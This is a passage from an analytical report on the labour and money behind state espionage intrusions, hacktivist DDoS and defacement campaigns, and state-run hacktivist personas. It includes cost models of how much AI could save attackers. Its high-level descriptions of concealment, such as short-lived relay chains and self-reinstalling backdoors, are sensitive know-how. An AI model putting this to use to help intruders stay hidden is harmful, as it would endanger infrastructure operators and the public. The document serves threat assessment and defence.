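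Intrusions like Volt Typhoon's can be discovered years after they begin. Bamber and Shelley date the campaign from mid-2021, but access that had lasted five years by February 2024 must have begun by early 2019. Other victims may have lost the logs that would show how long the group had access.

### BRICKSTORM: paying for engineering instead

Other Chinese state hackers have put more of their effort into software. CISA (2025), with the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, reported that such hackers were using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM to keep long-term access, mostly to government bodies and IT companies. BRICKSTORM runs on Windows and VMware vSphere, which lets one physical machine run many virtual ones.

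The Hacker News (2025) describes BRICKSTORM as a custom implant that lets its operators type commands and copy, change or delete files. According to Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*, the implant hides its traffic under several layers of encryption and monitors itself so that it can restart or reinstall if interrupted. This automates some of the upkeep that Volt Typhoon's members did by returning to compromised networks.

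CISA investigated one of these cases. CRN's *5 Things To Know On VMware ‘Brickstorm’ Attacks* reports that the hackers gained lasting access in April 2024 and put BRICKSTORM on the server that managed the victim's virtual machines. They also reached three servers that handle logins. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by CRN, said the hackers seem to belong to an organisation that has "heavily invested" in espionage. This description is plausible, but it includes no figure for that investment.

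Custom malware also requires ongoing work. The agencies analysed eight samples of BRICKSTORM in their first report on 4 December 2025 and added three more on 19 December. Features varied between the samples, which suggests that developers kept working on the program. The agencies also published ways to detect it, and one such publication can force the malware's owners to change it on every victim's network at once.

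The two approaches overlap, since BRICKSTORM's operators also used real passwords stolen from backups and login servers. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint advisory with agencies from six other countries, describes a third approach that is cheaper than either. The hackers who used it had help from Integrity Technology Group, the Beijing contractor whose files may have leaked in August 2026.

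These hackers scanned for weak systems automatically, guessed passwords on email servers and copied emails with scripts. The advisory lists eight flaws, half of them from 2016 or earlier and the newest from 2023. The victims had years to fix them, so the hackers did not need expensive exploits. They probably spent more on large-scale scanning, which let them choose among whichever organisations were vulnerable, whereas an intruder who needs access to one particular water utility cannot choose an easier target.

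### Volt Typhoon in 2026

Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that American and allied authorities warned earlier in 2026 that Chinese hacking groups were making wide use of covert networks of hijacked devices. The most detailed recent evidence on Volt Typhoon itself comes from a company report, Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026). It describes a relay system that the group has used since November 2023, shortly before American authorities began to dismantle its earlier network of hijacked routers. The group relied on the new system more heavily once the dismantling began.

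Silent Train is a series of short-lived chains of hijacked devices. According to Zetter, the group uses each chain once, to enter a single target, and then discards it. Horka told Kapko that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average, and the group cleaned up extensively afterwards. Horka said this considerable effort went "purely to making important operations difficult to discover and trace".

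A two-minute rebuild probably requires software that automates most of the process and a stock of already compromised devices. The group used more than 27 classes of device and reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain. Concealment therefore seems to require a lot of preparation as well as continuing work, and someone investigating a single victim would not have seen the preparation.

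The new evidence also suggests that entry takes more resources than it appeared to in 2024. Black Lotus Labs links Volt Typhoon to four confirmed zero-days and one likely one. They were in systems that administrators use to manage many computers or networks, so one exploit could give access to a whole organisation and sometimes its customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network*, reports that Cisco's researchers have linked key-stealing malware to infrastructure that overlaps with Silent Train. Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence than catching the group using the malware, but Volt Typhoon may now depend more on custom tools than the 2024 advisory implied.

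Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims in three years, including telephone companies, defence contractors, universities with military ties and water and energy suppliers. Many are in Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major military bases. According to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Energy Department facilities were also affected. Horka warns that this count is incomplete.

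Zetter points out that officials had called the group highly sophisticated for years while publishing little evidence for it. The 2024 advisory describes mostly simple methods, used carefully. Silent Train is better evidence of sophistication, most of which went toward staying hidden.

A group can also rent this kind of concealment. QTFY, the contractor whose web domains American authorities seized in August, ran a relay system that the Justice Department (2026) calls QTRouter. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* reports that China's army and Ministry of State Security were the main users of QTRouter and QScan, which hackers had used against American agencies since 2018.

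Black Lotus Labs' *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) found that QTFY's relays ran partly on commercial services that people in China buy to get around internet censorship. Customers received a preconfigured router and could use ready-made routes, so they did not have to hijack devices themselves.

A single takedown can disrupt every customer of a shared relay system. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, explains that the seizure was possible because QTFY had written fixed web addresses into its software. He still expects China to keep using such networks because they are so useful. Silent Train is harder to take down because its chains exist for only a few hours, but this means Volt Typhoon has to build a new chain for every visit.

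### The monthly cost of staying hidden

Breaking in takes effort once per victim, but staying hidden takes effort for as long as the intruder keeps the access. People change their passwords, administrators replace equipment and install new security tools, and the relays the intruder connects through disappear. An intruder who ignores these changes may find in a crisis that the access stopped working a year earlier.

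Suppose it takes 200 hours to study the engineering firm with 150 staff and break into it. Keeping the access then takes ten hours a month: four to check that it works, three to replace relays and passwords, and three to track changes in the network. The table shows how the share of hours spent on getting in and on keeping access changes over time.

| Time held | Total labour | Upkeep's share | Saved if AI cuts entry work by 90% | Saved if AI cuts upkeep by 90% |
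|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 210 hours | 5% | 86% | 4% |
| 1 year | 320 hours | 38% | 56% | 34% |
| 5 years | 800 hours | 75% | 23% | 68% |

An attacker who leaves after a month gains almost nothing from spending less on maintaining access, but one who stays for five years gains three times as much from that as from spending less on breaking in. This can be true even if both have the same skills and break in the same way.

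The ten hours are only a guess, and the true figure could be much lower. If the intruder made one four-hour visit every three months and did nothing else, five years of upkeep would take 80 hours, or 29% of the total. Speeding up entry would then save more time than speeding up upkeep. Volt Typhoon's known password thefts were months or years apart, which is consistent with visits this rare, although the thefts don't reflect the work of running the relays.

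Even at ten hours a month per network, holding 300 networks would take 3,000 hours a month, or about 19 full-time workers. A state could afford to pay them, but it may be harder to find 19 people who can do this without getting caught.

Software like BRICKSTORM can replace some of this labour if the group has enough victims. If a backdoor takes 2,000 hours to develop and saves five hours per victim each month, the group recovers the development time after 400 months of access in total, for example 20 networks held for 20 months each. A group with three or four important targets would do better to keep typing commands by hand.

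Discovery adds to the work, because a state has to replace the access it loses. If it always wants access to 100 networks and victims discover 2% of its intrusions each month, it has to break into two new networks a month, which takes 400 hours on top of the 1,000 hours of upkeep. Spending one more hour a month on caution in each network would add 100 hours, but would save time overall if it reduced the rate of discovery to below 1.5%. At a rate of 1%, 55% of the original intrusions would survive for five years, compared with 30% at 2%.

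This calculation treats networks as interchangeable, but a state that wants to disrupt a particular port cannot substitute a different one. A victim that has just expelled an intruder is also likely to be more careful, and the investigation may reveal methods that the group is using elsewhere. An AI model that helped intruders avoid detection could therefore be worth more to such a state than the labour it saved, even if it didn't speed up break-ins.

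## Counts and measurements of hacktivist attacks

Unlike Volt Typhoon, which depends on nobody noticing its attacks, hacktivists announce theirs, often on the messaging service Telegram, so anyone can count them. But many counts rely on the groups' own claims, and groups that want attention have good reason to exaggerate.

Most hacktivist attacks are DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Some are defacements, in which the attacker replaces a website's pages with a message. A few are hack-and-leak operations, in which the attacker steals private material and publishes it to damage or embarrass its owner.

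| Form | What the attacker needs first | Work for each further target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | Traffic from volunteers, a rented service or hijacked machines | Adding an address to a list and announcing the attack | The site stops responding and people hear about it |
| Defacement | A tool that finds and exploits a common flaw | Almost none, if the tool scans automatically | The changed page appears in a public archive |
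| Hack-and-leak | Access to private files | A new intrusion, then sorting the files | The published material harms or embarrasses its owner |

### More than half of recorded incidents

ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, classed 57.3% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 as ideology-driven. DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of all incidents. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the total was 8,257 and that most of the data came from open sources. CTAC separately counted 5,418 incidents in 2025, of which 44.4% were DDoS attacks.

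ENISA's previous edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025 and has more detail on hacktivists. It attributes 79% of 4,875 incidents to them. Of the hacktivist incidents, 91.5% were DDoS attacks, 5.1% were claimed intrusions and 3.4% were data breaches.

DDoS attacks fell from 76.7% of all incidents in that edition to 51.3% in the next, although the percentages imply that the number recorded rose from about 3,740 to 4,240. Their share fell because ENISA had started to track more types of cybercrime, including data breaches and fraud (Hinton, 2026, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*).

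These shares are also a poor measure of effort. A ransomware crew may work for weeks on an attack that counts as one incident. NoName057(16), the most active pro-Russian group, attacks a median of 50 targets a day, according to Clowser, of the security company Recorded Future. In 12 weeks at that rate, its targets would equal the number of DDoS attacks ENISA recorded in a year, although many of them are outside the EU. Espionage is underrepresented in recent data because analysts typically document it six months to more than four years later.

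Few of the attacks seem to have done much harm. Hinton quotes ENISA's finding that ideology-driven claims in 2025 "did not result in large-scale or significant impact". Organisations in critical sectors told the agency they regard DDoS as "noise". In the previous edition, Boutemeur and colleagues found confirmed slowdowns or outages in about 1.5% of the attacks by Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, which were slightly more disruptive than the other leading groups. NoName057(16) caused almost no confirmed outages.

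### Rented and donated traffic

A hacktivist who wants to take down the engineering firm's website can rent the traffic from a "booter", a service that lets people with little technical skill launch DDoS attacks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found subscriptions starting at a few dollars, with unlimited use for about $20 a month. An attack typically lasts five to ten minutes, but customers can run several. Booters can overwhelm unprotected servers but often cannot take down major websites.

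Police have reduced the supply of this traffic only briefly. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest booters, and in May 2023 the FBI and its partners seized 13 more. Vu and colleagues studied the effects using millions of attack records and data on visits to the seized sites. More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. The number of DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave, but for six weeks at most. The second wave had little effect.

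NoName057(16) gets its traffic from volunteers. They knowingly install a program called DDoSia, and the group motivates them with propaganda, points and rankings, according to SOCRadar's *An Analysis of NoName057(16) and the DDoSia Project* (2026). Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* explains that the program fetches a list of targets from the group's servers and floods those websites with junk requests.

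The volunteers supply the computers and internet connections, so the organisers mainly have to maintain the program and a few servers. Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks* found an average of six control servers running at any time since mid-2025, after the group recovered from a police operation. The servers don't last long, so the group has to keep replacing them. Adding a target costs the organisers almost nothing, but each target then gets less traffic unless more volunteers join.

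### Choosing, timing and announcing

If traffic is this cheap, most of the remaining effort probably goes into choosing targets and publicising attacks. Suppose a hacktivist rents a booter for $20 a month and spends an hour a day on these two tasks. At $6 an hour, about what i-Soon paid its hackers, a month of this labour is worth $180, so the traffic makes up 10% of the total cost. An AI model that made the traffic free would save the hacktivist at most that 10%. The hour a day is a guess, and the traffic would cost more against a well-protected target.

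For a group as active as NoName057(16), the same work could be a full-time job, since ten minutes on each of 50 targets a day adds up to more than eight hours.

The timing of attacks suggests that hacktivists follow the news closely. Boutemeur and colleagues found that activity usually peaked after announcements related to Ukraine. For example, NoName057(16) attacked Belgium's electoral infrastructure for seven days in a row because Belgium had promised Ukraine military equipment. Clowser reports that the group's daily targets rose to 82 on 6 August 2024, in response to a Ukrainian offensive into Russia's Kursk region. According to CERT-EU, attackers targeted eight national elections in and around the EU in 2025, most of them with DDoS attacks by supposed hacktivists.

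Good timing can turn a minor attack into national news. NoName057(16) attacked several Swiss websites around the time of President Zelenskyy's address to the Swiss Parliament. The attackers did not leak any data, but Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that wide media coverage had given the group the attention it wanted.

Yilmaz, Cetin and colleagues found in *Assessing the Silent Frontlines* (2024) that smaller pro-Russian groups tended to copy their targets from a larger one, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. Groups that do this need almost no effort to choose targets.

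Announcements also help keep volunteers interested and sending traffic. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) followed the Cyber Army of Palestine, a volunteer group that formed a week after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Its main Telegram channel offered propaganda, training and attack tools to over 13,000 subscribers. The administrators posted up to about 25 announcements a day in the first month, then almost none, and subscribers' reactions dwindled too. The researchers think both administrators and subscribers had lost interest. A group that relies on volunteers therefore probably has to keep giving them something to celebrate.

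### Defacement takes little planning

A defacer has to break into a website, but usually not into the systems behind it. Most defacers use ready-made tools to scan a country's websites for known flaws. They deface whichever sites are vulnerable and report the defacements to an online archive, where other defacers can see them.

For the same study, Vu and colleagues analysed 105,432 defacements from the five most popular archives, covering August 2023 to January 2024. The defacers reported these themselves, but the researchers removed duplicates and checked the data partly by hand. They found 1,791 defacements of Israeli websites, by 439 people or groups, and 25 of Palestinian websites. The first defacements came within hours of the Hamas attack, and the number peaked at nearly 140 on 19 October. After three weeks, only about five defacers were still active.

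The targets were mostly unimportant. About 76% of the defaced sites were Israeli business sites, and the researchers found little evidence of successful attacks on prominent organisations. Ten defacers accounted for 56% of the attacks, so a high count can be the work of very few people.

It is also unclear how many of these defacements were hacktivism. Only 31% supported the Palestinians, and 12% only advertised the defacer's name. Among defacements in the war between Russia and Ukraine, only about 7% supported either side. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, concluded that defacers acted mostly for fun and chose targets opportunistically.

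The leading DDoS groups seem to put their effort into choosing targets and getting publicity, as hacktivists in general are commonly said to do. Mass defacers don't seem to fit this description, since they attack whatever sites a scanning tool finds. An AI model that was good at picking symbolic targets would therefore make little difference to them.

### Did the websites really go down?

A group that announces a DDoS attack gains attention even if the website keeps working. Boutemeur and colleagues think this may explain why NoName057(16) attacks so often but causes little disruption. They suggest its campaign may be partly an information operation, meant to influence opinion more than to stop services. The group made 63% of the claims by the five most active groups, so its claims strongly affect the totals.

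Another group, Z-Pentest Alliance, publishes videos of its members tampering with industrial control equipment they reached over the internet. Boutemeur and colleagues say that these attacks reportedly had no significant effect on operations, and that the videos are meant to make the threat look bigger.

To check the groups' claims, Yilmaz and colleagues collected 1,257 targets from seven Telegram groups and Liberator, a pro-Ukrainian attack tool, between November 2022 and April 2023. They tried to load each target about every 15 minutes for at least 14 days, from servers in Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and Russia. People and a language model sorted the responses, because a website that isn't working can still return an error page.

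In the study, 30.6% of the targets were down throughout, 68.1% were down some of the time and 1.3% were always available. Pro-Russian groups kept 36% of their targets down throughout, compared with 25% for pro-Ukrainian groups. Only about 13% of all targets showed signs of using a DDoS protection service.

These figures probably overstate the damage. Monitoring started after a group named a target, so a website that was already broken would count as completely down. Of the 1,257 targets, 387 were IP addresses, some of which may never have displayed a public web page. Some of the errors, such as missing pages, can have causes other than a flood of traffic.

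The 68.1% is even harder to interpret. A website that is checked every 15 minutes for 14 days has to pass 1,344 checks to count as unaffected. If a healthy website fails one check in a thousand for ordinary reasons, it has a 26% chance of passing them all. Running the same checks on similar websites that nobody had attacked would show how many failures to expect without an attack.

ENISA's figure of 1.5% has the opposite weakness, because it covers only disruptions that someone explicitly confirmed. A town council whose website is slow for ten minutes may not notice or tell anyone. The two results differ about twentyfold, perhaps partly because the EU websites in ENISA's data were better protected than the Russian and Ukrainian ones Yilmaz and colleagues monitored. The true rate for EU websites could lie anywhere between the two.

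Researchers can also avoid relying on claims by recording the attack traffic itself. Vu and colleagues used several dozen honeypots, decoy machines that look as if attackers could use them to amplify traffic. Over six months, the honeypots recorded more than 3,000 attacks on Israeli targets and about 600 on Palestinian ones. Attacks on Palestinian targets rose from almost none before the war to more than 60 a day at their peak, then fell sharply after a month. But these honeypots detect only amplification attacks, which are one type of DDoS attack, and they can't show who was behind an attack or whether the website went down.

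### Hack-and-leak costs more like espionage

In a hack-and-leak operation, the attacker has to get into a network or email account that holds interesting material, copy that material, find something damaging in it, and publish it where journalists or the public will notice. The attacker cannot rely on rented traffic or an automatic scan to do this.

The earlier examples assumed that attackers would spend 200 hours studying the engineering firm and breaking in, and 167 hours reading the 10,000 documents left after filtering. The total of 367 hours is about 12 times the labour in the month of DDoS attacks described above. Little of the work on the engineering firm would help in an attack on a second firm.

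Like Cl0p, a leaker can skip some of a spy's work, such as keeping access for years. The leaker can also publish the files without reading them and leave others to sort them, at the risk that nobody will. An employee who already has access to the files does not need to break in.

*Getting Bored of Cyberwar* distinguishes the "committed, persistent attention" behind the war's prominent leaks from the brief interest of defacers and other low-level attackers. It also says that leaks are hard to measure because they are few and differ enormously in impact. They may be the work of hacktivists, states or dissidents inside the organisation. A single leak could do more harm than thousands of DDoS attacks, but data breaches made up only 3.4% of the hacktivist incidents in ENISA's 2025 edition, or about 130 in a year, and not all of these were necessarily leaks of this kind.

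AI could therefore matter more for hack-and-leak than for the other two forms. A group that can only flood websites today would gain little from cheaper traffic, but AI that helped it break into networks and read documents could let it carry out hack-and-leak attacks too.

Speed may be as important to such a group as skill. One person working 40 hours a week would need about nine weeks to do the 367 hours of work on the engineering firm, whereas nearly all the defacers in the Gaza war had stopped after three weeks.

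## Attribution evidence on hacktivist names run by states

Groups that call themselves hacktivists sometimes carry out hack-and-leak operations and destructive attacks, which take far more work than flooding a website with traffic. In some cases a state seems to have done part of that work. The people behind a persona, the public name used to claim an operation, may be volunteers, intelligence officers or both. If a state supplies the access or the tools, the group's own effort is a poor guide to the total effort behind the attack.

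### How investigators link a name to a state

Indictments usually give the most detail, including dates, payments and quoted messages. But a grand jury hears only the prosecutors' side, and defendants who stay in Russia or Iran rarely face a trial that would test the evidence. Governments can impose sanctions without a trial, and when they announce them, they often explain little about how they know who was responsible. Intelligence agencies can draw on secret sources and usually state how confident they are, but outsiders can't check their reasoning.

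Outsiders can more easily check technical overlap, such as two leak sites on the same server. But overlap may only mean that two groups share a supplier. Several separate Chinese hacking groups, for example, used QTFY's relays.

These kinds of evidence often depend on one another. DomainTools Investigations (2026) concludes with high confidence that three Iranian personas are a single operation. The evidence includes its own review of website records and old Telegram posts, as well as US government reports and other companies' research. Five publications that agree may therefore provide far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

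In December 2025 American officials described the origins of one group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR), with different degrees of certainty. The Justice Department announced that, according to an indictment, Russian military intelligence (the GRU) had "founded, funded, and directed" the group. The indictment itself, *United States of America v. Victoria Eduardovna Dubranova* (2025), filed in a federal court in California, is more cautious. It links the online name "Cyber_1ce_Killer" to at least one GRU officer and says that other members believed the person using it worked for the Russian government. A joint advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, says that a GRU unit "likely" supported the group's creation. The announcement is the least reliable of the three sources because it goes further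 than the indictment it summarises.

### CARR: a paymaster and a hundred members

CARR appeared in early 2022 and at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors. The indictment alleges that Cyber_1ce_Killer told its leaders what kinds of victims to attack and paid for subscriptions to DDoS services. He also opened the group's Instagram, Twitter and YouTube accounts and asked at least six people to promote its posts. In September 2023 he sent a member 30 stolen Ukrainian logins to publish.

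The members looked for individual victims, carried out the attacks and filmed them. Dubranova, a Ukrainian, allegedly edited the footage into videos and managed a paid service that promoted the group's Telegram channel. When another member broke into a Californian meat plant in November 2024, she promised a video within 40 minutes. She has pleaded not guilty.

The state seems to have paid for some of the cheapest parts of these operations, since basic DDoS subscriptions cost about $20 a month. Its protection may have been worth more to the members than its money. According to the indictment, a co-defendant coached Dubranova on how to flee to Russia, gave her the phone number of an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service, and told her that border guards in Belarus had received an FSB travel paper for her. She still ended up in an American court, but the prospect of refuge reduces the risk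 of exposure, a benefit that purchase records don't show.

In March 2024 Cyber_1ce_Killer wrote that his organisation would stop paying for DDoS attacks because they did no damage. He told the group to concentrate on destroying the enemy's information systems. According to the joint advisory, suspected GRU officers probably funded DDoS tools until at least September 2024, so the cut may have been incomplete or temporary.

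The group's intrusions don't seem to have depended on that money. The indictment lists 11 successful intrusions into industrial systems, seven of them after the March message. In one, about 200,000 gallons of water overflowed at a Texas utility. At the meat plant, more than 2,000 pounds of meat spoiled and an ammonia leak forced an evacuation.

The FBI, CISA and NSA say that by late September 2024 CARR's administrators were unhappy with the GRU's support, and that they and an administrator of NoName057(16) set up a new group, Z-Pentest, without GRU involvement. The indictment treats Z-Pentest as another name that CARR's members used. If the agencies are right, the hacktivists kept using the same methods without a state sponsor.

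### NoName057(16): salaried organisers, volunteer traffic

The evidence suggests the state did much more for NoName057(16), whose volunteers supply the traffic for its DDoS attacks. The joint advisory attributes the group to an organisation known as CISM. The Justice Department says the Russian president ordered CISM's creation in 2018, supposedly to keep the internet safe for young people. The agencies say CISM's executives and employees developed the DDoSia program, paid for the servers, ran Telegram channels and chose the targets. The Justice Department also says the volunteers who launched the most attacks received cryptocurrency.

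NoName057(16) appears to have been less independent of the state than CARR, although the Justice Department's labels, "state-sanctioned" for NoName057(16) and "state-sponsored" for CARR, suggest the opposite. CARR's members had a contact who paid some of their bills. Some of NoName057(16)'s organisers apparently worked for a state-created body and could treat choosing 50 targets a day as part of their jobs.

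State backing also helps to explain how the group survives police action. Red Hot Cyber's *Uncovering Russia's Cyber Operations* (2025) describes Eastwood, a European police operation that took down more than 100 of the group's servers in 2025 and led to arrests in France and Spain. The group recovered. An organisation with an institutional budget can replace servers more easily than volunteers who have to raise the money.

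### Handala: one team breaks in, another takes the credit

In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four web domains that it says Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security used for psychological operations. Two belonged to Handala, a persona that had just claimed a destructive attack on an American medical technology company. A third was used in 2022 to claim responsibility for stealing documents from the Albanian government, which was sheltering an Iranian opposition group.

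The FBI linked the four domains through shared leak sites, Iranian internet addresses and a common way of operating. This evidence ties the personas to one another and to Iran more firmly than to any one ministry. Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) reports that a Telegram channel affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named the late Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as Handala's commander. It would be unusual for the Iranian side to admit this, but a single Telegram channel is weak evidence.

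The best evidence of who did which phase comes from an earlier persona, Karma. Check Point Research's *Bad Karma, No Justice* describes a victim whose network one Iranian team had occupied for over a year. That team was connected to an infected machine at the moment a new, much cruder backdoor appeared on it. Connections to the network then began to come from a different set of internet addresses. In one of its first known actions, the second team used an account that controlled the whole Windows network, so it had probably received passwords or other information along with the access. It later deployed a wiper, which is software that destroys data.

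The second team also operates Handala, according to Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026). The team works quickly and by hand, using several data-wiping methods at once, including a script written with the help of AI.

A victim who saw only the second team would greatly underestimate the work behind such an attack. Suppose the first team spends 200 hours breaking into the engineering firm with 150 staff, then ten hours a month for a year keeping the access. The second team needs 20 hours to wipe the machines and announce the attack. That is 6% of the 340 hours, so an AI model that cut the second team's work by 90% would reduce the total by about 5%. Wiping the network also ends the access, so the state would need another 200 hours to get back in, if it still could.

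Check Point Research also found signs that the first team handed over targets systematically, so this victim was probably not the only one. Handala may still break into some networks without help.

The publicity side of such an operation is easy to rebuild. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that Handala's website was running again a day after the seizure. In November 2026 the group told Reuters that it had sent bomb threats to "prisons across the United States". Officials confirmed that the threat had appeared on inmates' tablets in three jails, according to the resulting article, The Jerusalem Post's *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*.

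Handala also gave Reuters about 130 gigabytes of stolen data and claimed to have compromised three companies that supply jails. One supplier denied being a target, and another would neither confirm nor deny a breach. If the group got in through a supplier, one intrusion may have reached many jails, much as Cl0p got the data of several organisations from one MOVEit server.

### CyberAv3ngers: a state attack can also be cheap

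In 2024 the United States sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's cyber command over attacks on industrial controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. The Treasury Department's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*, names the officials but not the persona they supposedly worked behind. CyberScoop's *U.S. government sanctions Iranian officials over Pennsylvania water facility hack* identifies the persona as the "Cyber Av3ngers" and calls it flimsy. If the attribution is right, the state probably paid for every phase and the persona was little more than a name.

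Those phases may not have taken much work. The attackers compromised at least 75 devices, and the Treasury Department describes them posting images on the screens without disrupting any critical service. But *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a later advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, says the campaign had disruptive effects and that the attackers had written custom code for the controllers, which takes more skill than changing a picture.

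The same advisory describes a new campaign against industrial controllers that has run since at least March 2026. The agencies compare it with the earlier attacks but attribute it only to an "Iranian-affiliated" group, not to CyberAv3ngers. At one victim, the attackers left a controller's program working but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. This probably required someone who understood the industrial process. The agencies found that pro-Russian hacktivists, in contrast, often misunderstand the processes they try to disrupt.

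### Inventing, funding or tolerating a group

These cases involve different relationships with a state, and each leads to a different cost profile.

| What the state does | Example | What the state pays for | What others supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a persona | Handala, CyberAv3ngers | Probably every phase | Little, apart from some help with publicity |
| Funds a real group | CARR | Attack traffic, direction, some publicity | Research on victims, intrusions, videos |
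| Tolerates a group | Z-Pentest, if the agencies are right about the split | Nothing directly, though it may shield members from arrest | Every phase |

NoName057(16) falls between the first two rows, because state employees apparently created it but real volunteers joined. A group's relationship with a state can also change, as CARR's did. The agencies think members of Sector16, a newer group that works with Z-Pentest, may have received indirect support in exchange for particular operations.

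AI would help these groups in different ways. Intelligence officers who run an invented hacktivist persona may be able to get access to a target's network from another team, so an AI model that breaks into networks could save them labour without making new attacks possible. A group that the state merely tolerates has no such team to ask, so the same model could let members who can otherwise only flood a company's website with traffic wipe its computers.

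### Spies and criminals

States also hire people who hack for money. One American indictment alleges that FSB officers conspired to "protect, direct, facilitate, and pay criminal hackers" who broke into email providers (Justice Department). The Justice Department's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged for Conspiring to Hack* alleges that a civilian helped GRU officers attack Ukraine before the 2022 invasion.

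An agency that hires a criminal can pay for a single job without training and employing someone permanently. It can also offer protection, which can keep a wanted hacker out of prison and costs the state little, possibly less than the fee.

Money can also be a motive for people who work with or for a state. The Treasury Department says Iranian hackers had earlier carried out ransomware attacks on American critical infrastructure, though it doesn't say who kept any ransom. Dubranova allegedly sold another member of CARR a stolen database of thousands of people's personal details.

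DomainTools Investigations' *MrHex* (2026) describes a group that began as a data marketplace in December 2025 and later published leaks in support of Iran. One member claimed that Handala had given the group material about Israeli and American targets to redistribute, and some of that material did appear on the group's sites. The group may be doing part of Handala's publicity in exchange for data to sell. It also has a reason to exaggerate the connection, since a link to a famous hacking group could make its data easier to sell. After its websites went down in October, it returned to selling data on a forum.

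### When "hacktivist" describes only the announcement

In an operation like the one Check Point Research investigated, the label "hacktivist" describes little beyond the publicity phase. Until the handover, a team that worked like Volt Typhoon maintained the long-term access. An analyst who classifies the whole attack as hacktivism will conclude that hacktivists can stay hidden in a network for a year.

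NoName057(16) is so active that a Russian state project may account for a large share of recorded hacktivism. But this hardly changes the resources those attacks need, because a flood of junk traffic takes few resources whether a state employee or an enthusiast chooses the target.

Most other claimed attacks are also simple. FBI, CISA and NSA say that most pro-Russian groups lack direct ties to a government and use cheap methods that others can easily copy. The groups typically search the internet for industrial equipment with a default or weak password and change whatever settings they find. They often research the victim only after the break-in, which reverses the order of the kill chain, and frequently misidentify it.

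Most hacktivist incidents still fit the usual picture of cheap, opportunistic attacks. That picture fits worst when an attack depended on months of hidden access or detailed knowledge of the victim's equipment. For those attacks, a state's spending pattern is a better starting assumption, even if the evidence doesn't yet show which state was involved.

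## Schemes that rank attackers by capability

A state can hide its contribution to an attack behind a persona, so some analysts ignore names and rank attacks by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, developed in consultation with experts. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

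| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
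| OC5 | 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and skill but can already reach sensitive systems.

### Operations, not attackers

The levels rank operations, and RAND offers each level's title, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, only as an example of who might fit. If an experienced hacker sends the same attack to everyone, the operation counts as OC1. If an intelligence agency gives one employee three weeks and $5,000 to get into a weakly protected company, that is roughly an OC2 operation. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states.

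The budgets are hard to compare with the costs in earlier sections because the definitions don't specify whether the budgets include wages. A hundred people working for a year would cost about $1.2 million at the wages i-Soon paid its hackers, but $50 million, five times the OC4 budget, at the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues used.

The budgets also leave out most of what an attacker spent beforehand. They cover "the specific operation", and the definitions list existing infrastructure separately, without a price. RAND warns that a figure such as $500,000 for a browser exploit can mislead for state attackers, because states keep and reuse such tools. In the break-even formula, the OC budget therefore covers the marginal cost *m* but only part of the fixed cost *F*.

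The evidence for the upper levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. Many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### A scale for one kind of theft

RAND wrote the levels for one crime, the theft of an AI model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. It did not consider attackers who want to collect a ransom, cut off power or get publicity. To steal the weights, a thief has to reach well-guarded servers and copy the data, which takes up terabytes for the largest models, without anyone noticing. RAND listed 38 methods that could help with this.

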